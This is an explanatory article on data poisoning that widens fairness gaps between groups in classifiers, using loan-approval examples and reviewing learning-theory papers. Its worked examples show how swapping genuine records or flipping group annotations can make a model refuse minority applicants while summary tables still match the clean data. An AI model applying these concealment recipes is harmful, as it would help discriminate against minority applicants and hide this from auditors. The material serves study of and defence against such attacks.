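# Clean-label data poisoning with marked points: how an attacker can bias a model's outcomes between groups

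## Background: group disparity, data poisoning and what "clean-label" means

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. In clean-label poisoning, every record the attacker plants has a correct label, so someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Researchers have mostly studied poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy or makes it misclassify one chosen image, but poisoning can also make a model treat one social group worse than another. To do this, the attacker may need to control only a small share of the training set, as long as it can tell the records it controls, called marked points, from the rest. The people who train the model can't tell them apart.

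### How a classifier learns from records

A classifier is a rule that maps the description of a case to a decision. For example, a bank might use one to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its training set is a list of past applicants. Each record holds features (income, debts, years in the current job), a label (repaid or defaulted) and a group annotation, which is the applicant's recorded sex or race and may be wrong. Sex or race is the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, write the features as X, the protected attribute as A and the label as Y, and assume that clean records are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The risk of a rule h is P(h(X) ≠ Y), the probability that it misclassifies a new case.

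The bank chooses from a family of rules fixed in advance, called the hypothesis class. One such family is all rules that give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features and approve anyone whose total is above a cutoff. The bank cannot compute the risk because it does not know the distribution, so it picks the rule in the family with the lowest average error on the training records. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every record counts equally in the average, including any that an attacker supplied.

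Several rules often tie for the lowest training error, and the choice among them can affect how vulnerable a learner is to poisoning. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example. Inputs are points between 0 and 1, and each rule predicts "positive" inside some interval and "negative" outside it. Suppose every point's true label is negative. One learner returns the empty interval whenever it has seen no positive example, so it is never wrong. Another returns the longest interval that contains no training point, which fits the training data equally well. An attacker can make the second learner misclassify a chosen point by adding correctly labeled negative examples in the other gaps until the gap around that point is the longest.

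Blum and colleagues note that when the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule, adding correctly labelled points cannot raise an ERM learner's overall error rate by much. The attacker can still influence where the errors fall.

### Three ways to measure a gap between groups

The table gives an invented bank's decisions on 150 applicants. It includes what the refused applicants would have done, which a real bank never learns.

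| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Would default | 40 | 30 |
| Would default, but approved | 8 (20%) | 3 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 56 (56%) | 15 (30%) |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between the two groups, |P(h(X)=1 | A=0) − P(h(X)=1 | A=1)|. For this bank it is 56 minus 30, or 26 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those people whose true label is favourable, here those who would repay. For this bank it is 80 minus 60, or 20 percentage points.

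The equalised odds gap covers both kinds of error. The bank wrongly refuses 20% of majority repayers and 40% of minority repayers, a difference of 20 points. It wrongly approves 20% of majority defaulters and 10% of minority defaulters, a difference of 10 points. Papers combine these two differences in different ways. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the larger, which gives 20. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) uses the average, which gives 15. A sum would give 30. The second paper's average also keeps the signs of the differences, so opposite gaps can cancel. If the bank had approved 12 of the 30 minority defaulters, the signed average would be zero while the maximum stayed at 20. Readers comparing gaps across papers therefore need to check which version each one reports.

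Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) were dissatisfied with demographic parity and proposed the equal opportunity and equalised odds criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank with perfect foresight would approve 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority in the table, so its demographic parity gap would be 20 points even though its other two gaps would be zero. A bank can also reach demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. The paper also rejects the idea that a model is fair if it never sees the protected attribute, since other features often encode it. Its own criteria treat the label as correct, so they inherit any flaws in the label.

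None of this has to show up in the model's accuracy. In the invented bank example, accuracy is 80% for the majority and 78% for the minority.

### What a poisoner may want

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training stage, unlike evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a finished model. Access to the training stage can be cheap. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. In a set of 400 million records, that is 40,000 records. The attacker's share of the final training set is the corruption rate, α. Some papers instead give the ratio ε of poison to clean data, so α = ε/(1+ε).

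Formally, data poisoning consists of two nested optimization problems. In the inner problem, the learner fits the model with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned records that make this fitted model score best on the attacker's objective. That objective distinguishes one kind of poisoning from another.

The oldest objective of data poisoning is to make the model worse for everyone. NIST describes an attack in which attackers planted spam full of words from ordinary mail, causing spam filters to block legitimate messages. An operator who watches the usual performance figures will normally notice such damage.

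In a less noticeable kind of attack, the attacker tries to change the prediction for only one person or image. Success varies widely with the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) launched 900 such attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, running each attack eight times with poison making up 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials. These figures describe a strong attacker, with full knowledge of the clean data and the training scheme.

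Changing a whole group's outcomes is a different aim from either. Suppose poisoning led the invented bank to refuse six more minority repayers and approve six more majority repayers. The model would still be wrong about 31 people out of 150, but it would now approve 90% of majority repayers and 30% of minority ones. The equal opportunity gap would grow from 20 points to 60. Attacks on accuracy do not automatically produce this effect. Solans and colleagues ran a standard accuracy attack beside their own on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and the accuracy attack affected fairness far less.

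*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed credit decisions.

This aim fits poorly into the usual classifications. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts goals into untargeted, targeted and backdoor. A backdoor is a trigger pattern that changes the prediction for any input containing it, so it is more a means than a goal. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a field that has expanded from degrading accuracy to targeted attacks, backdoors and the contamination of language models, but it doesn't mention groups either. NIST comes closer by listing subpopulation attacks, which target everyone who matches some set of features, under targeted poisoning.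 However, the attacker in these attacks wants errors inside the subpopulation, regardless of how another group is treated.

### Three meanings of "clean-label"

Authors use "clean-label" for at least three different conditions, and an attack can meet one while failing another.

Blum and colleagues call a planted record clean if its label agrees with the true labelling function, the rule that assigns every possible input its one correct label. This definition is exact and convenient for proofs, but it assumes that such a rule exists. They analyse only that case because, in the more general agnostic setting, it is "unclear how to best define" the term.

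A "correct" label is hard to define when people with the same description have different outcomes. Suppose 100 loan applicants are identical on paper, and 70 repay while 30 default. If the correct label is the more likely outcome, the 30 honest records of default are mislabeled. If it is any outcome that really occurs, an attacker can add 100 more defaulters with the same description, each correctly labeled, and raise the default rate in the data from 30% to 65%. One could sensibly require the attacker's labels to follow the true odds of 70 to 30, but nobody can verify this from a single record because the condition applies to the whole batch.

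In the second meaning, set out by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the poison must look correctly labelled to an expert observer. A picture of a frog with imperceptible changes to its pixels, still labelled "frog", meets this requirement. There is evidence that looking correctly labelled helps poison escape detection. For *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), 48 professional labellers from three companies inspected images from 16 different attacks. They caught 91.67% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels, but did much worse when the attacker had changed only the images. Most papers declare an attack either clean or dirty, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats cleanliness as a matter of degree and proposes measuring how far human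 labellers agree with the labels in the poisoned data.

This second test is much weaker outside pictures and text. In a table of loans, a flipped label will often pass inspection, because a borrower with a healthy income who is marked "defaulted" could just have had bad luck.

In the strictest sense, a clean-label record is entirely genuine, with a real person's own features, annotation and outcome. Chang and colleagues call an attack that uses only such records adversarial sampling. The attacker has a pool of records from the same population as the clean data and chooses only which of them go into the training set. They reason that someone inside a lender may be unable to forge applications but able to leave some out. They contrast this with adversarial labelling, where the attacker may also flip labels.

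A genuine record can look wrong to an inspector, such as that of a heavily indebted applicant who repaid. The altered frog looks right but isn't genuine. A record with a correct label and a falsified group annotation satisfies the first two meanings, because neither covers the annotation.

NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, whether or not those labels are correct. Whether the labels are true or only look right then depends on how they are assigned. People who label pictures by eye produce labels that look right to a person, while a ledger of repayments produces labels that are roughly true. The term is still used loosely. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022), for example, classifies the frog attack as "watermarking" and treats "clean-label" as a separate category.

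### From malicious noise to attacks on fairness

Theoretical work on data poisoning predates the first known attack. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced malicious noise, in which an adversary has a fixed chance of controlling each training example and may replace it with anything. Valiant suspected that learning would be feasible only at very low error rates, and *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li) later gave this some formal support. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

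Theoretical work on poisoning with correctly labelled data began in 2017, when Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody analysed an attacker who can, with some fixed probability, replace each training example with another correctly labelled one. A year later, Shafahi and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks under the name "clean-label". They retrained the last layer of an image classifier to tell dogs from fish, added a single altered picture to the training data, and repeated this for 1,099 different targets. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. They acknowledge that this setting made the attack easier, because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so was certain to fit the poison. When they retrained every layer of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

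Three groups then published attacks on fairness in 2020, most of which were not clean-label in any of the three senses. In April, Solans and colleagues started from real records with flipped labels, because a point that the model already classifies correctly gives their search procedure no direction to move in. In December, Mehrabi and colleagues placed poisoned points next to those of chosen people, in the same demographic group but with the opposite label. Only the adversarial sampling of Chang and colleagues, from June, leaves every record intact. It mainly targeted the accuracy of models trained under an equalised odds constraint, but it also widened the gap between groups on fresh data.

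## What marking points gives the attacker

Konstantinov and Lampert study attacks on fairness using Valiant's malicious noise. In their version, the data reach the learner in four steps:

1. Nature supplies a clean dataset of n independent draws from the true distribution.
2. Each record receives a mark with probability α, whatever it contains. α is below one half.
3. The attacker replaces the marked records with anything it likes, including new features, group annotations and labels. The unmarked records stay as they were.
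4. The learner receives all n records without the marks.

With 10,000 records and α = 2%, the attacker gets 200 marked records, give or take 30. The attacker also knows the true distribution, every clean record and the learner's algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner sees only the final dataset. Some of Konstantinov and Lampert's learning algorithms also require α and the minority's share of the population as inputs. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating both by having a trusted authority check a small random sample.

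This attacker is deliberately stronger than a realistic one. A learner that withstands it will withstand any weaker attacker with the same α, but a proof that this attacker can succeed doesn't show that a realistic one, such as a loan officer, could.

"Marked" is the term in learning theory. "Sentinel point" isn't an established term, though it would be a natural name for a record that the attacker can recognise later.

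Valiant's original attacker knew slightly less, because records arrived one at a time and the attacker had to rewrite each marked record before seeing the later ones. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the version in which the attacker sees everything before rewriting any records "strong malicious noise". According to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), the two versions are equivalent.

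### Four versions of the attacker

In malicious noise, the model above, chance determines which points are marked. In nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and chooses which records to replace. The attacker's budget is about the same in both models. For nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues let the number of replacements vary as if it were set by coin tosses. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) instead uses a fixed maximum, and it classes nasty noise as a form of poisoning. Konstantinov and Lampert used the weaker malicious-noise attacker because it was already strong enough for their negative results.

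Fairness researchers have also studied nasty noise. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) starts with an attacker who picks a limited share of the records and changes only their group annotations. It then extends its guarantees to full nasty noise, provided no group is too small.

Malicious and nasty noise both allow false labels, but p-tampering, the 2017 model with random marks, requires correct ones. Its parameter p corresponds to α. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) requires each replacement to be a record that could have come from the true distribution. The attacker can still change the features almost freely or submit the same record repeatedly. The paper calls such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that it collected its records honestly.

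The rule has a loophole if the clean data already contain some wrong labels, because a mislabelled record could then also have come from the true distribution. If 1% of labels are wrong and p = 2%, the attacker could raise that share to 3%. A shorter version of the paper also covers a more limited attacker, who may only swap a marked record for one fresh random draw. That attacker could raise the share of wrong labels to at most 1.02%.

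Clean-label injection has no marking step. In the work of Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, the attacker can't change existing records but can add as many correctly labelled ones as it likes. It knows the training set, the true labelling function and the case it wants the model to get wrong. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the example of a company or political party that floods the internet with positive articles about its cause.

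Blum, Hanneke and colleagues measure a learner's weakness by its attackable rate, the share of cases that an attacker could make it misclassify by adding records. The attacker may choose different additions for each case, so a high attackable rate doesn't show that a single poisoned dataset could harm a whole group.

| Model | Who picks the records | What the attacker may put in | Can it delete records of its choice? |
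|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Chance | Anything | No |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | Anything | Yes |
| p-tampering | Chance | Correctly labelled records | No |
| Clean-label injection | Nobody, since the attacker only adds | Correctly labelled records | No |

### Why it helps to choose the marks

An attacker who chooses the marks can pick which clean records to delete. Blanc and colleagues describe nasty noise as removing a share α of the records and then adding the same number of corrupted ones. When the marks are random, the learner also loses some clean records, but the rest are still a fair sample of the population, only slightly smaller.

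The difference is large when labels have to be correct. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists, a problem that is learnable from clean data usually stays learnable under p-tampering, for any p below 1. With enough data, the untouched records exclude every seriously wrong rule, and the poison can't exclude the right one because its labels are correct.

This guarantee fails if the attacker can see a record before deciding whether to use some of its budget on it. Suppose that loan applicants come in 20 equally common types, and that the learner knows everything except whether type 20 repays. An attacker with a budget of 10% can replace every type 20 applicant, about 5% of the records, with a genuine type 19 applicant. Every label is still true, but the learner can only guess about type 20, however much data it collects. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a construction like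 this in their proof. If type 20 is a small social group, its members bear all the resulting errors.

Choosing which points to mark also helps an attacker who targets one person. Let μ be the probability that the learner misclassifies this person after training on a random clean dataset. With random marks, the general attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues raises μ by pμ(1−μ)/(1+pμ−p). At p = 2%, a μ of 10% rises to only 10.2%. The attack works against any deterministic learner, and particular learners may be far more vulnerable. In later work, which Blum, Hanneke and colleagues summarise, the attacker chooses the marks. This attacker can push the same probability close to 100% by replacing roughly √m of the m training records with other correctly labelled ones. The share of records replaced shrinks as the dataset grows.

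If false labels are allowed, an attacker with random marks can partly imitate deletion by planting a copy of a genuine record with the opposite label. Some learners ignore contradictory pairs, so for them this has the same effect as deleting the original. But each replacement then takes two marked records, one to cancel the old record and one to add the new one. Blanc and colleagues show that if a learner of this kind can tolerate malicious noise at rate α, some learner can tolerate nasty noise at just under α/2. A clean-label attacker can't use this trick if each description has only one correct label, but often can in loan data, where identical applicants can have different outcomes.

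Other learners can do much worse when the attacker chooses which points to mark. Blanc and colleagues study algorithms that run in reasonable time and need to work for only one known distribution of inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they construct problems where such algorithms can tolerate malicious noise at any multiple of the rate at which they can tolerate nasty noise, such as 1,000 times. They describe these problems as artificial. For algorithms that must work for every distribution, they find the two kinds of noise about equally hard to handle.

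### Recognising marked points later

In these models, the attacker uses the marks once, when it rewrites the data. An attacker that wants to act again later needs a way to recognise its points. The simplest is a private list, such as the application numbers of the loans that a corrupt employee entered. The attacker could also plant a pattern, such as an unusual run of digits in the stated income, or rely on a natural trait of some subpopulation, such as living in a certain postcode and working in a certain trade. A natural trait requires no change to any record, but honest records will have it too.

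An attacker who assembles the dataset, or who controls the order in which the training program reads it, can use any of these marks to select records. At prediction time, a list of old application numbers is little help because the applicants are new. The attacker needs a trigger it can add to an application, or a trait that new applicants share with the poisoned records.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, formally describe how an attacker can carry information from training to prediction. In their hybrid attacks, the attacker first poisons the training data, then uses what it remembers to alter inputs to the finished model. In the version they analyse, the attacker poisons the data only by removing records, so every remaining label is correct. They prove that for some problems no learner can withstand this, even if the attacker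 removes a tiny fraction of the data. The marked points are then missing from the training set, so nobody could find them by inspecting it.

### A worked example with 10,000 records

Suppose a bank has 10,000 training records, 1,000 of them belong to a minority, and the attacker's budget is 2%. For a fixed loan-approval rule, how far can the attacker move the share of minority records that the rule approves, measured on the training set?

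If records are marked at random and the attacker can't change anyone's group, about 20 of the 200 marked records will belong to the minority. If the rule refuses all 1,000 minority applicants, the attacker can rewrite those 20 records so that the rule approves them, which raises the minority approval rate from 0% to 2%.

If the attacker can also change the group, it can use all 200 marked records by turning each into a minority applicant whom the rule approves. The training set then contains 980 untouched minority records and 200 planted ones, so the rate rises to 200/1,180, or about 17%.

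Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove that random marks allow no more than this. Let r be the minority's true approval rate and P0 its share of the population. Let a be the share of the whole dataset that the attacker plants in the minority, and E the part of a that the rule approves. The observed rate is then

((1−α)P0·r + E) / ((1−α)P0 + a),

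which differs from r by

(E − a·r) / ((1−α)P0 + a).

The upward move is largest, at α/((1−α)P0 + α), when r is zero and the attacker uses its whole budget on approved minority records, so that E = a = α. Konstantinov and Lampert's earlier bound covers both groups together and allows for chance variation in the sample, but is much looser, at 75 points for these numbers.

An attacker who chooses the marks doesn't need to change anyone's group. The attacker picks 200 minority applicants whom the rule refuses and rewrites their records so that the rule approves them. This moves the rate by 20 percentage points (200/1,000, or α/P0). This figure and the first attacker's 2 points are simple counts for this example, not published bounds.

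The 17 and 20 points look close, but an attacker with random marks can move the rate by 17 points only if it starts at 0% or 100%. The gap is much wider if the rule approves half of the minority to begin with:

| Attacker | Largest possible move | Move upwards from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random marks, group membership fixed | α = 2 points | 1 point |
| Random marks, free replacement | α/((1−α)P0 + α) ≈ 17 points | 8.5 points |
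| Chosen marks | α/P0 = 20 points | 20 points |

With random marks, about 490 approved and 490 refused minority records remain, and the attacker can only dilute them with the 200 planted records. An attacker who chooses the marks removes 200 refusals and adds 200 approvals.

An attacker who chooses which records to mark can concentrate the marks on a small group. Random marks fall on each group in proportion to its size, so an attacker who can mark 2% of all records, and can't change group membership, controls about 2% of the minority's records however small the minority is. If the same attacker can choose the marks, they can control 20% of the minority's records when the minority is 10% of the data, 40% when it is 5%, and all of them when it is 2%.

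A requirement that labels be correct offers little protection here, because the attacker can plant real minority applicants whom the rule approves, if it can find enough of them. Injection works about as well as random marks with free replacement. Adding 204 such applicants to the 10,000 clean records makes α 2% and again moves the rate from 0% to 17%.

These are changes in a measured rate, and a learner that never compares the groups may not react to them. But a learner that tries to equalise approval rates could correct a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the rule really approves 50% of each group, and an attacker who chooses the marks makes the minority's rate look like 70%. The learner could make the rates look equal by randomly refusing two in seven of the minority applicants it would have approved. Among real applicants, this would cut the minority's approval rate from 50% to about 36%.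 Only 1.4% of the bank's decisions would change, so its overall accuracy would stay almost the same.

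## How group gaps can move while the feature distribution stays the same

An attacker who adds many approved minority applicants to a training set changes its makeup, and someone might notice by comparing its incomes, debts or group sizes with those of the bank's real applicants. A more careful attacker keeps the feature distribution the same, so each kind of applicant appears as often as before. Whether this attacker can still widen the gap between groups depends on how far people's features determine their label and group.

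### When the attacker has no room

Suppose that any two applicants with the same features x always have the same label, f(x), and belong to the same group, g(x). If all labels and group annotations are correct, every record has the form (x, g(x), f(x)), whoever supplied it. The data distribution then depends only on P(x), the share of records with features x, so an attacker who leaves every P(x) unchanged leaves the whole distribution unchanged. Every rule has the same error rate and the same gap between groups as on clean data, so a learner with unlimited data has no basis for choosing a different rule, whether or not points are marked.

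In the earlier example with 20 types of loan applicant, the attacker kept every label true but removed type 20 from the data. That changed the feature distribution, so the argument above doesn't apply.

More generally, the share of records with features x, group a and label y is

P(x, a, y) = P(x) · P(a | x) · P(y | x, a).

Here P(a | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to group a, and P(y | x, a) is the share of those people whose label is y. If P(x) has to stay the same, the attacker must change one of the other two terms or use something that the formula leaves out. In practice, it has several openings:

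- People with the same features can have different outcomes. The attacker can choose which of them the learner sees, which changes P(y | x, a) even though every label is true.
- Group annotations can be wrong, which changes P(a | x).
- The data can omit features that matter. If a bank records credit scores but not job security, an insider who knows which high scorers are about to lose their jobs can pick out likely defaulters.
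- Many training programs update the model after each small batch of records. The same records in a different order can produce a different model.
- An inspector can check only that the feature distribution looks roughly the same. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can still affect a model.

### A loan example

A hypothetical bank has training records for 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants. Half of each group has a high credit score and half has a low one. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers repay. The learner approves everyone with a given combination of group and score if at least half of the training records for that combination show repayment.

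| Cell | Records | Repaid, clean data | After 60 swaps | After 120 swaps | After 240 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, high score | 4,500 | 2,700 (60%) | 2,700 (60%) | 2,760 (61.3%) | 2,760 (61.3%) |
| Majority, low score | 4,500 | 900 (20%) | 900 (20%) | 900 (20%) | 840 (18.7%) |
| Minority, high score | 500 | 300 (60%) | 240 (48%) | 240 (48%) | 240 (48%) |
| Minority, low score | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 160 (32%) |

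On clean data, the learner approves all high scorers and refuses all low scorers. It approves half of each group and 75% of the people in each group who would repay, so the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are both zero. Its accuracy is 70%.

The attacker now replaces 60 records of high-scoring minority applicants who repaid with 60 genuine records of such applicants who defaulted. Every label and annotation is correct, and the cell still has 500 records, but only 48% are of applicants who repaid, so the learner refuses the whole cell. Real applicants haven't changed, and 60% of the high scorers it refuses would have repaid. The demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 0.5 and the equal opportunity gap from 0 to 0.75, while accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%.

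The attacker changed 0.6% of the records, and 51 swaps would have been enough. So few were needed only because the attacker could choose which records to replace. If the marks were random and every cell had to keep its size, the attacker could turn only the marked records in this cell into defaulters. That would lower the repayment rate to (1 − α) × 60%, which is below half only if α is more than one sixth. The attack also takes few swaps because the cell is small and its repayment rate is close to the cutoff. Flipping a cell of n records takes about n times the distance between its repayment rate and the cutoff, so a group half the size takes half as many swaps.

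The 60 swaps show up even in data that aren't broken down by group, because the repayment rate among all high scorers drops from 60% to 58.8%. The attacker can undo this drop with 60 opposite swaps in the majority, replacing high scorers who defaulted with high scorers who repaid. The full table of scores and labels is then exactly what it was before the attack. The change is visible only in data broken down by group, where the minority's overall repayment rate is now 34% instead of 40%.

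The attacker can hide that as well by making another 60 swaps among low-scoring minority applicants, this time adding people who repaid, and 60 opposite swaps among low-scoring majority applicants. After 240 swaps in total, or 2.4% of the data, the tables of group by score, group by label and score by label all match those of the clean data. The learner still refuses every minority applicant, and the reason is visible only in a table that combines group, score and label.

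The attack fails if the learner pools the two groups. After the first 60 swaps, 58.8% of all high scorers repay, so a learner that uses only scores still approves them all. The attacker would need 501 swaps to change that decision, and the bank would then refuse everyone in both groups, leaving no gap.

Deleting the group column isn't a reliable defence. If most high-scoring minority applicants live in one district and the learner uses district as a feature, the attacker can target that district instead. A learner may also need the group column during training to check whether its rule is fair, even if the finished rule never uses it.

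### Flipping only the group annotations

*Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) studies an attack on this kind of learner. The learner's rule predicts from features alone, but training selects the most accurate rule among those with no equal opportunity gap. The attacker may flip labels and group annotations but must leave the feature distribution unchanged. It knows the training procedure and tries to make the learner return a chosen target rule with as few flips as possible.

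The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker flips labels until the target is the most accurate rule on the data, ignoring fairness.
2. The attacker flips group annotations until the target appears to have no equal opportunity gap.

The second stage doesn't undo the first, because accuracy depends only on features and labels. The target is now the most accurate rule and also appears fair, so the learner returns it.

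Making the target look fair would not be enough, because many other rules also look fair. With two or more features, Jo and colleagues prove that infinitely many straight-line rules have no gap. For two groups, the argument starts with a line through any point and a rule that approves everyone on one side of it. After the line makes a half turn, the rule approves exactly the people it used to refuse. This reverses the sign of the gap between the groups, so the gap must have been zero somewhere during the turn.

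The first stage requires false labels. But the attacker can skip it if its target is the rule that the learner would have chosen without any fairness requirement, since that rule is already the most accurate. The attack then changes nothing except group annotations, and Jo and colleagues prove that no flipping attack can reach this target more cheaply. The smallest share of the data that the attacker must flip is

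C = |ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s).

Of all records, p is the share that belong to majority members whose true label is favourable and whom the target refuses, and q is the share that belong to such members whom it approves. For the minority, the corresponding shares are r (refused) and s (approved).

The invented bank with 150 applicants in the background section refused 12 and approved 48 of the majority applicants who would repay, and refused 8 and approved 12 of the minority applicants who would repay. For these counts, C is 240/60, or only four records. The attacker takes four of the eight refused minority repayers and annotates them as majority. In the altered data, the bank approves 48 of 64 majority repayers and 12 of 16 minority repayers, which is 75% in both cases, so the real gap of 20 percentage points no longer appears. Under a version of the formula for demographic parity, hiding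 the bank's 26-point gap takes about 16 flips.

This attack cancels the fairness requirement, so the learner ends up with the model it would have trained without one. The harm depends on how unfair that model is.

Jo and colleagues tested the annotation-only attack on 6,000 synthetic records with two features, flipping 3.2% of the training data. They measured the gap as the largest difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, among people whose true label is favourable. The difference between the two groups' rates can be up to twice this gap. A model with no fairness requirement had a gap of 0.19 and an accuracy of 88%.

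| Fair learner | Gap, clean data | Gap, random annotation flips | Gap, targeted annotation flips | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraints | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 79% | 85% |
| Err-Tol | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 81% | 88% |
| FR-Train, which uses a clean validation set | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 79% | 82% |

The attack widened the gap for all three learners and made them more accurate, because they were no longer held to a requirement that had lowered their accuracy. An operator who watched only accuracy would think the model had improved. The results come from one artificial dataset and five repetitions, so the effects may differ in size on real data.

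Random errors in annotations can do similar damage if there are enough of them. In experiments on celebrity photographs, *FairSplit* (2026) reports a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points for a model trained without a fairness method. The paper's method reduced the gap to 28.3 points when 10% of group annotations were flipped at random, but with 30% flipped the gap was 53.1 points, no better than without the method.

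### A learner designed for false annotations

Err-Tol's poor result is surprising because *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* proposes it for data in which an attacker has altered the group annotations of up to a share η of the records, choosing which ones to alter. The paper also addresses accidental errors. For example, software that guesses people's missing race or sex can make the same mistake about many similar people, and methods designed for independent random errors don't allow for this.

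The paper measures fairness as the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. In one of its examples, 10,000 records are split evenly between two groups, and a rule approves 200 people in each. An attacker who can falsify the group annotations on 2% of the records can move all 200 approved members of one group into the other. The first group's approval rate then appears to be zero, so a fair rule gets the worst possible ratio, 0. This could make a learner reject the fair rule, whereas the attack by Jo and colleagues makes an unfair rule look fair.

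The example works because the rule approves so few people. Err-Tol therefore excludes rules that approve too few people in any group. It needs to know η and also a number λ, such that the best fair rule approves people from each group who make up at least a share λ of the population. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the best fair rule approves at least half of it, λ can be 0.1. Leaving aside a small allowance for sampling error, Err-Tol picks the most accurate rule that meets two conditions on the altered data:

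- In each annotated group, the people it approves make up at least λ − η of all records.
- Its fairness ratio is at least τ · ((1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ))², where τ is the ratio that the bank actually wants.

The second condition is looser than the bank's real requirement, because otherwise the attacker could make the best fair rule fail it. It can be much looser. With λ = 0.1, η = 1% and a desired ratio of 0.8, Err-Tol accepts any rule that scores above about 0.54 on the data. Jo and colleagues attribute Err-Tol's failure in their experiment to this relaxation. Their table supports this explanation, since random flips did almost as much damage as targeted ones.

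With enough data and η below λ/2, the paper proves that Err-Tol's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the best fair rule, and that Err-Tol's true fairness ratio falls short of τ by at most about 8ητ/(λ − 2η). Once η reaches λ/10, the permitted shortfall is as large as τ, so the theorem allows a ratio of zero. When λ is 0.1, that happens at a corruption rate of only 1%.

Err-Tol's failure in the synthetic experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem. Half of the people in that dataset had a favourable true label, so the correctly approved members of the smaller group can't have made up more than a quarter of the data. This means λ was at most 0.25 and the guarantee was already empty at 2.5%, below the 3.2% that the attacker flipped. The bound also covers attackers who replace whole records, as in the loan example. In that example, λ is 0.05 because the fair rule approves 500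 minority applicants out of 10,000 people. The guarantee is therefore empty from 0.5%, and the attacker replaced 0.6% of the records.

A better learner could not avoid the problem entirely. For all but very simple families of rules, the paper proves that when λ is small, any learner with a guaranteed shortfall below roughly η/(10λ) must lose a lot of accuracy in some cases. It also proves that without a lower limit on λ, no learner can guarantee both good accuracy and good fairness, however small η is. In these proofs, the attacker makes different populations look identical to the learner. The constants in the positive and negative results differ by a factor of at least 80, so the best achievable guarantee could be much stronger than Err-Tol's.

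Err-Tol did better in the paper's tests, where the attackers were not designed to be the worst possible. On the COMPAS criminal records, with sex as the protected attribute and 3.5% of annotations altered, an unconstrained model had a fairness ratio of 0.80 and an accuracy of 67%. Err-Tol had a ratio of 0.92 with 60% accuracy against one attacker, and 0.91 with 61% against another. Against the second attacker, a method designed for random errors had a higher ratio of 0.97, with 57% accuracy.

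### Which statistical checks can detect the change

Suppose the bank has a smaller set of trusted records from the same population and compares it with the training data. A comparison of features alone can't detect any of these attacks, because the feature distribution is the same by design. Collecting more data doesn't help. Whether other comparisons work depends on the attack:

| What the bank compares | 60 swaps | 120 swaps | 240 swaps | Targeted annotation flips |
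|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Features and labels | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Groups and labels | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| Groups, features and labels | Different | Different | Different | Different |

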